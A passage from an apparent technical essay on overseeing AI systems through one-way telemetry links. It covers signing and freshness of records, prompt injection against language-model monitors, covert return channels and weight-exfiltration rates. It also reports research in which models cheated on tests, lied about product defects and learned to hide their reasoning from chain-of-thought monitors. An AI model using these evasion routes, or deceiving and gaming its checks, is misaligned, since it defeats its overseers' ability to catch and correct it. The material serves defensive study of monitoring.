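The proof behind this estimate is incomplete because the two researchers analysed two ways of cheating but argued only informally that a third, signalling through the average itself, would do no better. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) later modelled the Pump as a communication system with feedback to study the leak more rigorously. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) describes two prototypes that the laboratory built.

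One bit a second is slow for stealing files, but it may be enough to reveal an alarm threshold, which an AI system might find with about ten yes-or-no answers. The monitor might leak those answers without malicious software if it took longer to examine suspicious records and the AI could observe the timing of the acknowledgements. The Pump also relies on its own software to keep other data from flowing back, so it protects the sender less than a diode does. It suits an overseer who worries more about losing telemetry than about revealing a few bits.

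### Checking that records are genuine and complete

Without a return path, the monitor has to judge each record by its contents. The collector signs each record with a private key, and the monitor checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot create signatures. If the collector and monitor shared one secret key, an intruder who took over the monitor could forge telemetry that incriminated the AI company. The private key should be in a security chip that the AI system cannot use.

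The signature should also cover a sequence number. If record 59 arrives straight after record 57, the monitor can detect that record 58 is missing or late. The collector has to keep its latest number through a restart, or an intruder could restart it and send a second record 57.

A *hash chain* helps the overseer fill such gaps later. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so record 58 contains the hash of record 57. If record 57 never arrives, an inspector can retrieve it from the collector's disk months later and check its hash against the one in record 58. If someone has substituted a harmless record, the hashes won't match, even if the substitute was signed with the correct key.

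Prompt delivery also protects older records if someone steals that key. The thief could sign a new version of last year's records, but the overseer would already have the originals. *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, 2022) calls this property *forward authenticity*. It depends on recording the evidence well before anyone is likely to steal the key.

Sequence numbers and hash chains reveal a gap only when a later record arrives. If the monitor receives nothing after record 57, it cannot determine whether record 58 exists.

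### Checking that records are fresh

An intruder could record a quiet day's telemetry and replay it during an attack, and the signatures would still be valid. Over a two-way link, the overseer can prevent this by sending a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that the collector must include in its next signed record. Nobody could have signed that record before the nonce existed.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, describes two alternatives in IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In one, a separate service regularly sends the same new identifier to both parties, and the collector puts the latest one in its records. This still needs a route into the site, and an attacker who blocked new identifiers could keep the collector in the past. The other method, signed timestamps, needs no regular incoming message. The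 monitor accepts a record as fresh if:

time of checking − time in the record < threshold

The threshold must allow for ordinary delays and differences between the clocks. If the collector sends a batch every 60 seconds, delivery takes up to one second, and the clocks may differ by five seconds, the threshold must exceed 66 seconds. Copies that the collector sends an hour later will fail this test, so the monitor can use them to fill gaps but not as evidence of what is happening now.

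Clocks also drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or more than ten minutes a year. The monitor can correct for a steady drift by comparing timestamps with arrival times, but an intruder could exploit this correction by delaying the telemetry by an extra two seconds each day. After a month, the overseer would be watching events a minute late, and the delay would look like a slow clock.

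An independent source of time would expose the delay. Fuchs proposes a security chip that counts ticks of its own clock. The chip signs its current count, and the collector sends a hash of the signed count to a trusted time service. The service returns a signed timestamp, and the chip signs its count again along with a hash of the reply. The timestamp must fall between the two counts, so anyone can convert later counts into real times. Fuchs suggests about one update a minute for audit logs and says the method can work across "diode-like" devices.

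The telemetry can cross a diode, but the time service's reply has to get in, so an assessor has to treat that connection as a return path. The proposal never became a standard, and the draft expired in January 2023.

The IETF document suggests a compromise for devices whose clocks are trustworthy but not synchronised. A single exchange with a nonce establishes the difference between the clocks, and any number of timestamped messages can follow. An engineer could do the exchange in person when installing the collector and repeat it at each inspection.

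Timestamps stop an outsider from replaying old records, but they protect less against someone who controls the signing key and the clock. An AI company with both could prepare tomorrow's records today, unless each record had to contain a nonce the company had not yet seen. An overseer who suspects the company may therefore need a way to send challenges, while one who suspects only the AI system may be able to rely on a protected clock.

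A challenge does not need a fast connection. *ABLA* (Alexandersson, 2026) describes a challenge-and-response check for small devices that communicate with a rotating radar, over a link that carries only tens of bits a second to the device. In simulation, one exchange took about 1.9 seconds. An overseer could add a similarly slow inbound channel that accepted only a fixed-length number. The site would no longer be one-way, but an intruder could send much less through this channel than through an ordinary network connection.

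### Collectors that check themselves on a schedule

A collector can produce valid signatures even if it is no longer running the right software. *Remote attestation* lets a device prove what it is running. *DB-PAISA* (2024) explains that the verifier usually sends a challenge, and protected code on the device returns a signed report on its software. In the non-interactive version, the device decides when to make the report, so this version can work over a one-way link.

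*SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017) introduced the first protocol of this kind. To stop attackers from overwhelming small devices with fake requests, it has each device ignore requests and start its own check. Because the device may be corrupted, protected hardware can start the check instead, using a clock that the rest of the device cannot change.

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe such a schedule in detail. At time t, the device hashes its memory and records:

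M(t) = ⟨t, H(memory), MAC(t, H(memory))⟩

Here H is a hash function, and MAC is a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. Only the device's protected measuring code can use that key. Malware can delete or reorder the records, but it cannot forge one, so the verifier will detect the tampering.

The clock needs the same protection as the key. Otherwise malware could wait for a measurement, delete it, set the clock back and leave. It could then return after the device had made a clean measurement with the same timestamp.

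Malware that arrives and leaves between two measurements also escapes detection. If the device measures itself every ten minutes, malware that arrives at a random time and stays for four minutes has a 40% chance of being detected. If the malware can predict the schedule, the chance is zero. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals. The collector and the monitor could calculate the same irregular schedule from a shared secret, so that the monitor could predict when each report was due and the malware could not.

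In ERASMUS, the verifier occasionally collects the stored measurements. Over a diode, the collector would send each measurement immediately, and a missing report would be a warning. The monitor should receive the hash of the collector's software and compare it with its own list of approved software, rather than accept a report containing only the word "approved". Engineers have to give the overseer the new hash before they update the collector, or the first report after the update will raise a false alarm.

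This method suits a collector much better than an AI server, because a collector runs a small, fixed program that a device can measure in moments. Hashing a server's terabyte of memory at two gigabytes a second would take more than eight minutes, and the contents would keep changing as it ran.

### What silence can mean

The monitor receives no records when a coding agent has no work overnight, but also when the collector has crashed or an intruder has unplugged it. To distinguish an idle agent from a broken link, the collector can send a *heartbeat*, a signed message at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. Each heartbeat should contain the time and the latest record's number and hash. If the latest record is number 58 and the monitor has received only 57, it can immediately detect that the last one is missing.

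The overseer then has to decide how many missing heartbeats should raise an alarm. If the collector sends N heartbeats in a year and each has an independent chance q of getting lost, waiting for k losses in a row produces roughly this many false alarms a year:

N × qᵏ

With a heartbeat every ten seconds, N is about 3.15 million. If one in 1,000 gets lost, the results are:

| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Expected false alarms | Longest wait after the link fails |
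|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 9 a day | 10 seconds |
| 2 | About 3 a year | 20 seconds |
| 3 | About 1 in 300 years | 30 seconds |

The overseer should add a second or two to each wait to allow for ordinary delays. Waiting for three missed heartbeats is a sensible starting point here, because the extra ten seconds removes nearly all the false alarms.

This calculation covers only brief, unrelated losses. If the monitor takes two minutes to restart, it will miss twelve heartbeats in a row. A second receiving computer, fed by another splitter, can help locate the fault. If only one computer misses the heartbeats, the problem is probably at the overseer's end. If both do, it is more likely to be at the site or in the shared fibre. The silence alarm should run on a different machine from the monitor, because a monitor that has crashed cannot report its own failure.

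Heartbeats can continue after the useful telemetry has stopped, for example if one program sends them and a separate program that reads the AI system's logs fails. To test the whole path, the site can perform a harmless action, such as opening a particular file, at times known to the overseer, and the monitor can check that the matching record arrives. The AI system should not be able to tell these actions from ordinary work, or it could let the test records through and suppress others.

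An intruder could also exploit the alarm's tolerance for missing heartbeats. If the overseer ignores two, someone who can interrupt the link has nearly 30 seconds to act unobserved. When the link returns, the collector should resend everything it recorded during the interruption. Any gap that the collector never fills deserves investigation, however short.

The overseer can also compare the number of gaps with the link's normal performance. In Story and den Besten's Linux tests, losses not caused by a slow receiver affected about one packet in 50 million. At 1,000 packets a second, that rate would average fewer than two lost packets a day. Because such losses come in clusters, the overseer should count the gaps rather than the lost packets. One gap of 80 packets could easily be an ordinary fault, but 80 separate gaps in a day would suggest that the receiver is failing or that someone is choosing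 which records to remove.

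## Receiving telemetry without obeying it

Even a genuine and complete set of records may be unsafe to read, because it can contain text that the AI system chose.

### How data become commands

Some records do harm because the program that reads them has a flaw, as with the Witty worm. Others do harm because the program is designed to treat some data as instructions, as the logging library did in Log4Shell. Spreadsheets also do this. They treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so an overseer who opens logs in a spreadsheet may run a formula the AI system wrote.

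A language-model monitor can mistake text in its telemetry for instructions, a problem known as *prompt injection*. A person reading a log can also believe it and act on it.

Engineers can remove most of the danger from software flaws and unwanted features by simplifying the data. Misleading text is harder to guard against because it works through its meaning, so it remains dangerous as long as a language model or a person reads it.

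### Where to convert and where to check

For some years the UK's NCSC published a design pattern for safely importing data. In that pattern, software on the less trusted side converts a complex file into a simpler one, a one-way link carries it across, and a separate component on the more trusted side verifies it. The NCSC is now deprecating its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as they move between zones with different levels of trust.

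NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate risk. It assumes that attackers can develop or obtain attacks on unknown flaws and chain several together. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, so the assumption is also reasonable for overseeing AI systems.

The old pattern's order still makes sense for telemetry. The converter has to read whatever the AI system produced, so it is the component that a malformed record is most likely to compromise. If the converter sits at the site, an attacker who hijacks it can send any packets they like over the diode, but a checker at the far end examines each one. If it sat on the overseer's side, an attacker who hijacked it would already be inside the overseer's system.

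Many simple diode installations take in untrusted content through the diode and then mistakenly rely on software on the trusted side to make it safe. The NCSC does not count this as a cross-domain design. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure of the content first, in case the software has a flaw.

### One log record, stage by stage

When the coding agent installed a software package nobody asked for, the gateway recorded it in a log entry of about 2,300 characters. The entry includes the time, the agent's name and the command, along with everything the installer printed and the agent's own explanation.

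The gateway's TCP connection stops at the collector, which forwards only the content over UDP, as a diode's proxy does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this a *protocol break*. Nobody at the site can then use the link to exploit a flaw in the overseer's TCP software.

A protocol break does not stop attacks carried in the content. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists an earlier set of 13 NCSC principles, which treat attacks through network protocols and attacks through content as separate problems. Any encrypted data must also be decrypted before the content check, because the checker cannot read it otherwise. The NCSC warns that the device that handles the decrypted data holds a position of significant trust. Placing the converter at the site keeps the company's unencrypted logs on its own equipment.

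The collector then converts the entry into a record that is always 64 bytes long. One possible layout is:

| Field | In the gateway's log | In the fixed record | What the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 58 | 8 bytes | Any value, since the monitor checks the order |
| Time | 14:02:07 UTC | 8 bytes | Any time in the link's planned ten-year life |
| Agent | The agent's name | 2 bytes, here 17 | 1 to 500 |
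| Action | "Install package" | 1 byte, here 12 | 1 to 40 |
| Package | Name and version | 4 bytes, its position on an approved list, or 0 if absent | 0 to 200,000 |
| Result | "Success" | 1 byte, here 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Download size | 48,213 bytes | 8 bytes | 0 to 10 billion |
| Full log entry | About 2,300 characters | 32-byte hash | Any value |

The collector signs the record with a common type of signature that adds 64 bytes to the record's 64, so every packet carries exactly 128 bytes. Sending 100,000 records a second would use only about a tenth of a gigabit link.

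At the receiving end, the checker, which can be a small circuit, counts the bytes and compares each field with its limits. The circuit runs no program that a malformed record could hijack, and no field determines how much more it reads. Verifying the signature requires more complicated mathematics, so a separate program does that after the circuit has confirmed the length.

The NCSC recommends this "known good" approach, which admits only data with the expected structure and values. It also warns about content inside other content. If a field contains encoded data, a robust checker decodes and validates that data as well as checking the field's length and format. The 64-byte record avoids most of this work because it has no encoded fields. However, the checker can't tell from the hash's value alone whether it is valid, because any 32 bytes could be a valid hash. Later programs should therefore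 store and compare the hash but never interpret it.

The checker discards every packet that fails and should not try to repair it. Code that guesses what a malformed record was supposed to contain would be another complicated parser of untrusted data, with its own flaws. The checker should still count the failures. A working collector produces only valid records, so even one rejection deserves attention.

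Strict rejection gives the AI system a way to hide. If a strange file name made the converter fail, the system could give strange names to any files it didn't want the overseer to see. So the converter needs a code for "could not convert", which it sends with the usual sequence number and hash. Updates can also cause records to be lost. If engineers at the site add a forty-first action before the overseer updates the checker, the checker discards every record of that action, and nobody at the site gets an error message.

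The record goes to a machine that only examines telemetry. It has no email, no web browser and no passwords for other systems, and the overseer regularly reinstalls it from a clean copy. The NCSC advises that monitoring systems should observe and analyse but have no direct control over the equipment they monitor. An intruder who took over this machine could falsify the monitor's verdicts until the next reinstallation, but could not use it to reach anything else.

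All these checks test only a record's form. If a hijacked converter records the installation as action 3, "read file", every field is within its limits and the record passes. Detecting the false record requires a second source, such as a receipt from the package registry.

### What the numbers leave out

The 64 bytes show that agent 17 installed a package that was not on the approved list. That is enough to raise an alarm, but not to explain it. The package might be a harmless internal tool, or malware whose name is one letter away from a popular library's. The installer's output might have shown which it was, and the agent's explanation might have given a reason that someone could check, but both stayed at the site.

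Other actions lose more detail in a fixed format. One code for "run a program" would cover both compiling code and deleting the backups. A record of an outgoing message could show its length, but a progress report and a blackmail threat can be equally long. The fixed format works for anything the overseer can list or measure in advance, so it suits a monitor that watches for large transfers much better than one that has to judge intentions.

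A compromise is to allow a little text, such as package names of up to 40 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens. That rules out most characters with a special meaning to software. But with 37 permitted characters, a 40-character name can still carry about 208 bits, enough for a short sentence with hyphens between the words. Whoever reads the names is again reading text that the AI system may have chosen. Sending a package's position on a list instead of its name is safer because the overseer wrote the list, but someone then has to keep the list up to date.

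An overseer who needs the full text can send it to a separate, isolated environment. The NCSC suggests using diodes to bring hard-to-inspect data, such as logs and network captures, into such an environment for security monitoring. This is compatible with its warning about software that makes content safe, as long as the overseer treats everything in that environment as possibly contaminated.

To let the results out, the environment can be placed between two diodes, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls a *diode sandwich*. The full log entry arrives through one diode, and a short verdict leaves through the other, along with the entry's hash so that the overseer can match the verdict to the 64-byte record. The second diode must lead to the overseer, not back to the site. The NCSC considers it a mistake to use one diode in each direction for two-way communication managed by software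 on the trusted side.

### Why nobody can fully clean text

The standard way to handle a suspicious document is to rebuild it. Software takes the file apart, removes everything that does not conform to the file type's specification, and assembles a clean copy. It also extracts any embedded files and treats each one separately. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) explains that the remaining risk depends partly on how reliably the filter can confirm the file's type.

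Rebuilding a report can remove a hidden program but not a misleading sentence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the aim as changing the file's binary content while keeping its meaning, since a document that lost its meaning would be useless to the recipient. Even if a converter turned each page into a picture, a reader would still see every word.

Databases once had a similar problem, because programs mixed commands with text from users. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and telemetry as one sequence of words, and only training makes them treat the two differently. Labels such as "the following is untrusted data" help, but a model may still follow instructions that appear in the labeled data.

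A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will miss paraphrases. A more capable filter has to understand the text, so it is usually another language model, which can also be misled. No filter can remove every sentence that could change the monitor's verdict without also removing evidence, because a sentence such as "The user approved this installation" may be either the most important fact in a log or a lie.

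Such defences have often proved weaker than their published results suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

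A filter is still useful as a tripwire. Suppose it catches 99% of attempts. If the overseer only deletes what it catches, an AI system that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the overseer stops the system at the first detection, the AI has only about a 1% chance of succeeding before anyone notices. These figures don't hold if the AI can rehearse on a copy of the filter, because an attempt that works on the copy will probably work on the original.

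### Limiting what a misled model can do

The simplest safeguard is to give the language-model monitor very little power. It has no tools, credentials or network connection. It receives one log entry and the agent's assigned task, which should come from the company's scheduling system rather than from the agent. It returns one of four codes: routine, unusual, dangerous or unable to judge. A small program reads the code and treats any other output as an alarm, so the most that text in a log entry can do is make the monitor return the wrong code.

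The drawback is that the overseer gets a verdict without reasons, because an explanation would be free text that the AI system might have influenced. The overseer could also start the model afresh for every entry, so that a misleading entry affects only its own verdict. But then the monitor cannot detect patterns across entries. If an agent copies out a secret file in fifty small pieces, each copy may look routine.

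Some monitors need tools, perhaps to look up a package or search older logs. Researchers have designed ways to give a model tools without letting untrusted text decide how it uses them. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the overseer asks for every package that agent 17 installed today, with the registry's description of each:

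1. A *privileged* model reads the overseer's request but never sees the logs. It writes a short program that finds the installations, extracts the package names and looks each one up.
2. When the program needs a name from a log entry, a *quarantined* model reads the entry and returns the name in a fixed form. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
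4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those values against rules that people wrote in advance.

A log entry can affect which name the program looks up, but it cannot add a step that emails the logs out. When the quarantined model cannot find what it needs, it may report only that something is missing, because a description of what is missing could carry an instruction to the privileged model.

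Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI assistants handle tasks such as email and banking while some of the text they read is written to divert them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system, which made it more expensive to run.

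*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft that labels all data by how trustworthy and how secret they are. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name, and the planning model receives only the name. The planning model can use the name to pass the text to another tool, or query a separate model about the text and get back a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

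The planner may also open the text, but its own trust label then drops, as under Biba's less strict policy, and ordinary program code blocks any tool that requires trusted input. Nothing written in the text can override that block. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner can revise its plan as results come in, because it doesn't have to write the whole program first. Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo, and found that FIDES could complete a broad range of tasks with security guarantees. If a task's next step depends on the details of an untrusted text, the planner must still choose between reading the text and keeping access to the tools that require trusted input.

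Both designs protect a model's actions more than its conclusions. Debenedetti and colleagues state that CaMeL does not prevent an attack that only makes a model summarise an email wrongly, without changing the program's steps or where the data go. A monitor's verdict on a log entry is much like such a summary. CaMeL could stop a misled monitor from leaking its rules or deleting old logs, but the monitor might still call a dangerous entry routine. The 77% figure measures how much useful work an assistant can do with its tools protected, so an overseer cannot use it to estimate how often a monitor's verdicts would be right.

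### A second monitor that sees only numbers

The 64-byte records can go to a separate monitor that never receives text. This monitor might compare each agent's downloads, unlisted packages and failed actions with that agent's usual behaviour. The AI system can still influence the monitor by keeping its own transfers small, but this helps the overseer by limiting what the AI can do.

The overseer has to decide what happens when the two monitors disagree. Suppose the language model normally catches 90% of dangerous actions but only 10% when the text misleads it, and the numerical monitor catches 40% in both cases. On harmless records, the language model raises a false alarm 1% of the time and the numerical monitor 2%. If their errors are independent, the results for 100,000 records a day are:

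| Rule | Dangerous actions caught, honest text | Dangerous actions caught, misleading text | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 90% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Numerical monitor alone | 40% | 40% | 2,000 |
| Alarm if either raises one | 94% | 46% | 2,980 |
| Alarm only if both do | 36% | 4% | 20 |

Requiring both monitors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets misleading text cancel an alarm from the numerical monitor. Letting the language model dismiss the numerical monitor's alarms as unimportant amounts to the same rule. If the overseer suspects the AI system, the language model should be able to add alarms but not remove them.

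That leaves 2,980 false alarms a day. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 99 hours, or the full working day of 12 people. Reviewers could read only the records where the numbers look alarming and the language model flags nothing, which is the combination successful deception would produce. They would still have about 1,980 harmless records to read each day, and if ten actions a day were dangerous and all had misleading text, fewer than four of those ten would be among the records they read.

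Grouping alarms by agent is more promising, because an agent with twenty numerical alarms in an hour stands out more than a single record does. Making the numerical monitor more accurate also helps, because its alarms are the largest part of the workload and misleading text cannot affect them.

### People who read the logs

Someone has to read what the AI system wrote, for example to find out why an alarm went off. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people do not reliably spot hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the data become longer or more frequent. Its advice concerns reviewers who approve documents for release, but an overseer facing thousands of alarms a day has the same problem. The overseer's screen should show text as plain characters, with no working links or formatting, and make invisible characters visible.

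These measures do not help against a plausible excuse such as planned maintenance, which explains almost any unusual activity. The NCSC notes that operators may switch off some monitoring rules during maintenance to reduce false alarms, and recommends verifying that the work is legitimate because attackers could use it as cover. If a log entry mentions maintenance, the overseer should check the company's own schedule for the work, or call the person responsible using a number that did not come from the log.

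The order in which analysts see the evidence also matters, because reading the agent's explanation first may influence how they interpret everything else. If an analyst sees the numbers first and records a provisional decision, a colleague can see any later change of mind and ask which of the agent's claims caused it and whether anyone has confirmed that claim.

Rules for classified networks offer a model for deciding who should handle the text. New Zealand's GCSB requires agencies to keep a strictly limited list of "trusted sources", the people with authority to assess and approve transfers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires organisations to hold users accountable for every transfer they make. An overseer could apply both rules to anyone who copies text out of the isolated environment, because pasting a log into an email bypasses every check on incoming text.

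Decisions that weaken the monitoring need the most protection. An analyst persuaded by a log can add a package to the approved list, raise an alarm threshold or ask the site to restart an agent, and the diode can't prevent it. A second person who has seen the numerical records but not the AI system's explanation should have to approve such changes.

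## Finding information that leaks back in or out

An analyst who calls the site about an alarm and an engineer who arrives with a software update both carry information past the diode. An inspector has to find routes like these, because the AI system could learn about the monitor through them. The inspector also has to check whether secrets could leave the site inside permitted telemetry.

### Routes around the diode

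The two computers in Story and den Besten's experiments had a working diode between them but would still have failed an inspection, because two other connections joined them. One was an ordinary network cable through which the sender could log in to the receiver and control it. The other was the campus network, which the researchers used to manage both machines remotely. This setup was sensible for an experiment on packet loss, but in a real installation the sender would be the collector, and an AI system that took it over could log in to the monitor, read its rules and switch it off.

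Story and den Besten confirmed that their data used the diode by watching the activity lights on the media converters. On Linux they also set up the diode's network ports so other programs could not send traffic through them. These checks cover only what crosses the diode, not the other two cables. A vendor could give an inspector the same demonstration, and it would be convincing because the telemetry does arrive through the fibre.

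A better test is to unplug everything except the power and the diode, and wait. If a login fails, a clock drifts or an administrator complains, the inspector has found a connection that somebody relied on. Many servers also contain a small management computer, with its own network port, that lets administrators restart the server remotely. The inspector should look for it in the hardware, because the server's operating system may not list it.

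| Route | What could come back | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | Anything, including a remote login | Trace every cable and wireless card on both machines |
| Shared accounts | Locked accounts, changed passwords, files in common storage | Try one side's logins on the other, and list who can read the monitor's rules |
| Software updates | New detection rules, or a malicious program | Compare each update with an approved copy |
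| Time servers | Data hidden in the time | Ask for a clock that the overseer cannot adjust |
| Staff | Hints, files, instructions | Read the records of calls and visits |
| Response to an alarm | Whether the monitor noticed the last action | Compare the dates of alarms with events at the site |

Shared accounts are an easy leak to overlook because the directory that stores them usually runs on a third machine. If the overseer locks an account after an alarm, and the AI company's servers use the same directory, the lock appears on those servers within seconds.

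The timing of an update can reveal information by itself. A new version of the collector that arrives two days after an incident suggests that somebody noticed the incident. Story and den Besten turned off automatic updates during their tests, which also prevented this kind of leak, but a collector that stays in place for years will need some updates.

A time server's replies have room for a hidden message. The usual protocol, NTP, expresses the time in units of about a quarter of a nanosecond, while a computer's clock is rarely accurate to a microsecond. Whoever runs the server could therefore use the last 12 binary digits of a timestamp to carry a message without making the clock noticeably wrong. A collector that asks for the time every 64 seconds would take in about 16,000 bits a day this way, or two kilobytes, provided that a program at the site read those digits. Using a satellite receiver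 at the site instead would prevent the overseer from sending messages this way, although someone nearby with a transmitter could feed the receiver a false time.

Alarms are the hardest to hide, because an overseer who never reacted to them would have no use for a monitor. Some overseers may want to disguise their reactions by also pausing innocent agents at random, so that a pause no longer proves there was an alarm. But an agent that keeps running can still infer that it has probably not triggered one. To hide this as well, the overseer would have to delay responding to some real alarms, which is acceptable only for minor ones.

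An inspector can use a drill to test whether information leaks back from the monitor to the AI system. Every morning for 20 days, the overseer tosses a coin and, on heads, stages a false alarm at the monitor's end. The staff respond as usual. Every evening, someone at the site who can see everything the AI system can see guesses whether there was an alarm. A person guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence of a return path. A 20-day drill would probably not detect a faint leak.

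### Training the model on the monitor's verdicts

A model can also learn about its monitor through training, without any connection to it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If engineers lower the score whenever the monitor raises an alarm, they push the model towards behaviour that raises fewer alarms. The model might stop misbehaving or start misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, since both earn the same score.

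Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model checked its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, for signs of cheating. This monitor did far better than one that saw only actions, because the first model often wrote down its plan to cheat.

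Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Light pressure helped, but under too much, the model kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped writing down its intention to, so the monitor missed it. Another OpenAI researcher, in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, cites this work as evidence that using such a monitor as a reward compromises monitorability, and adds that training may also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content can teach a model to hide bad intentions rather than change its behaviour.

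Developers have created this return path by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring program in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training.

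An auditor could look for such errors by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring program received, as Redwood Research suggests. If 8% of samples contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the same check has a 1% chance of finding one. For rare errors, an automatic test is better. It changes only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and scores the attempt again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the reasoning is reaching the scoring program. Redwood Research estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

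It is less clear how much damage these accidents did. One Redwood Research writer guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidents are not the main cause. In this view, the models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers shapes the reasoning too. An audit of only what the scoring program received would miss this effect.

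A model can learn to evade a monitor just from reading a description of it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces an experiment that trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on invented documents. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that read its chain of thought and would have it shut down for reasoning about concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody penalised the model for what it wrote. The model still learned to make its strategy less legible while continuing to deny defects. In test conversations where the product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. The model therefore lied without being caught in about a third of these conversations.

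Further training reversed much of this. After 700 more steps, the model disclosed defects more often and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining lies. One version of the training eliminated deceptive answers on the test. However, the researchers knew which products had defects, and an overseer looking for unknown misbehaviour has no comparable record to check answers against.

An overseer has good reason to keep its detection rules and incident reports out of the training data of the models it watches. This conflicts with any duty to report publicly on its work, since published reports tend to end up in training data. OpenAI's agents had read the paper on ExploitGym before they spent days trying to defeat a check that the paper had led them to expect.

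The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training a chain of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. It allows for an exception for process supervision, which scores each step of a model's reasoning. This may improve safety, and future research could show that it is worth using even if it makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor. A developer who wants to try it should keep at least one other monitor whose verdicts never reach the training process. Otherwise nobody could tell whether alarms fell because the model was behaving better or because it had learned to hide bad behaviour.

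Engineers also pass on a little information when they choose which version of a model to release. Choosing whichever of 16 versions raised the fewest alarms conveys at most four bits about the monitor, because 2⁴ is 16. A training run with millions of scored attempts can convey far more. But even weak selection can favour a version that raises few alarms because its cheating is hard to see.

Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training does not guarantee that a model's reasoning stays readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Some architecture changes and improvements in text prediction also let a model solve more problems without writing down any reasoning. An overseer should therefore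 test whether each new model's reasoning is still readable, even when the developer has kept every verdict out of training.

### How long it takes to steal a model

Telemetry is supposed to leave the site, so an AI system or intruder who can influence it can try to send secrets out with it. Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total amount of data that leaves the servers to keep a thief from getting all the weights out.

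A terabyte of weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and the time to send it is that number divided by the speed of the link. A thief could shorten the wait by compressing the weights first. Brown and Mazeika showed in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that compression designed for theft could shrink a model up to 16 times with minimal trade-offs.

| Speed of the link | One terabyte | After 16-fold compression | A 256-bit encryption key |
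|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | Under a microsecond |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | Under a millisecond |
| 1 kilobit a second | 253 years | 16 years | A quarter of a second |

At a megabit a second, stealing the model's weights takes three months without compression and less than a week with it, which leaves the overseer far less time to notice. At a kilobit a second, the weights are safe for practical purposes, but a key or a password can still be leaked almost at once. No useful speed limit will protect secrets that small, so they have to be kept out of reach of anything that can influence the telemetry.

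A cap on telemetry also does little good if the same servers can send out more data by another route. A busy AI service might send its customers a terabyte of text a day, and its operator can't cap that without shutting out customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to limit how much an attacker could hide in that text. A separate computer repeats a sample of the model's answers with the same random choices and looks for words that a server that hadn't been tampered with would have been unlikely to produce. This cuts the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the total. At a terabyte a day, that leaves up to five gigabytes, so stealing a terabyte of weights would take at least 200 days instead of one. The check catches a server that alters the model's words, but it would not catch a message that the model itself generated,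 because the repeated run would contain the same message.

### Limiting what the telemetry can carry

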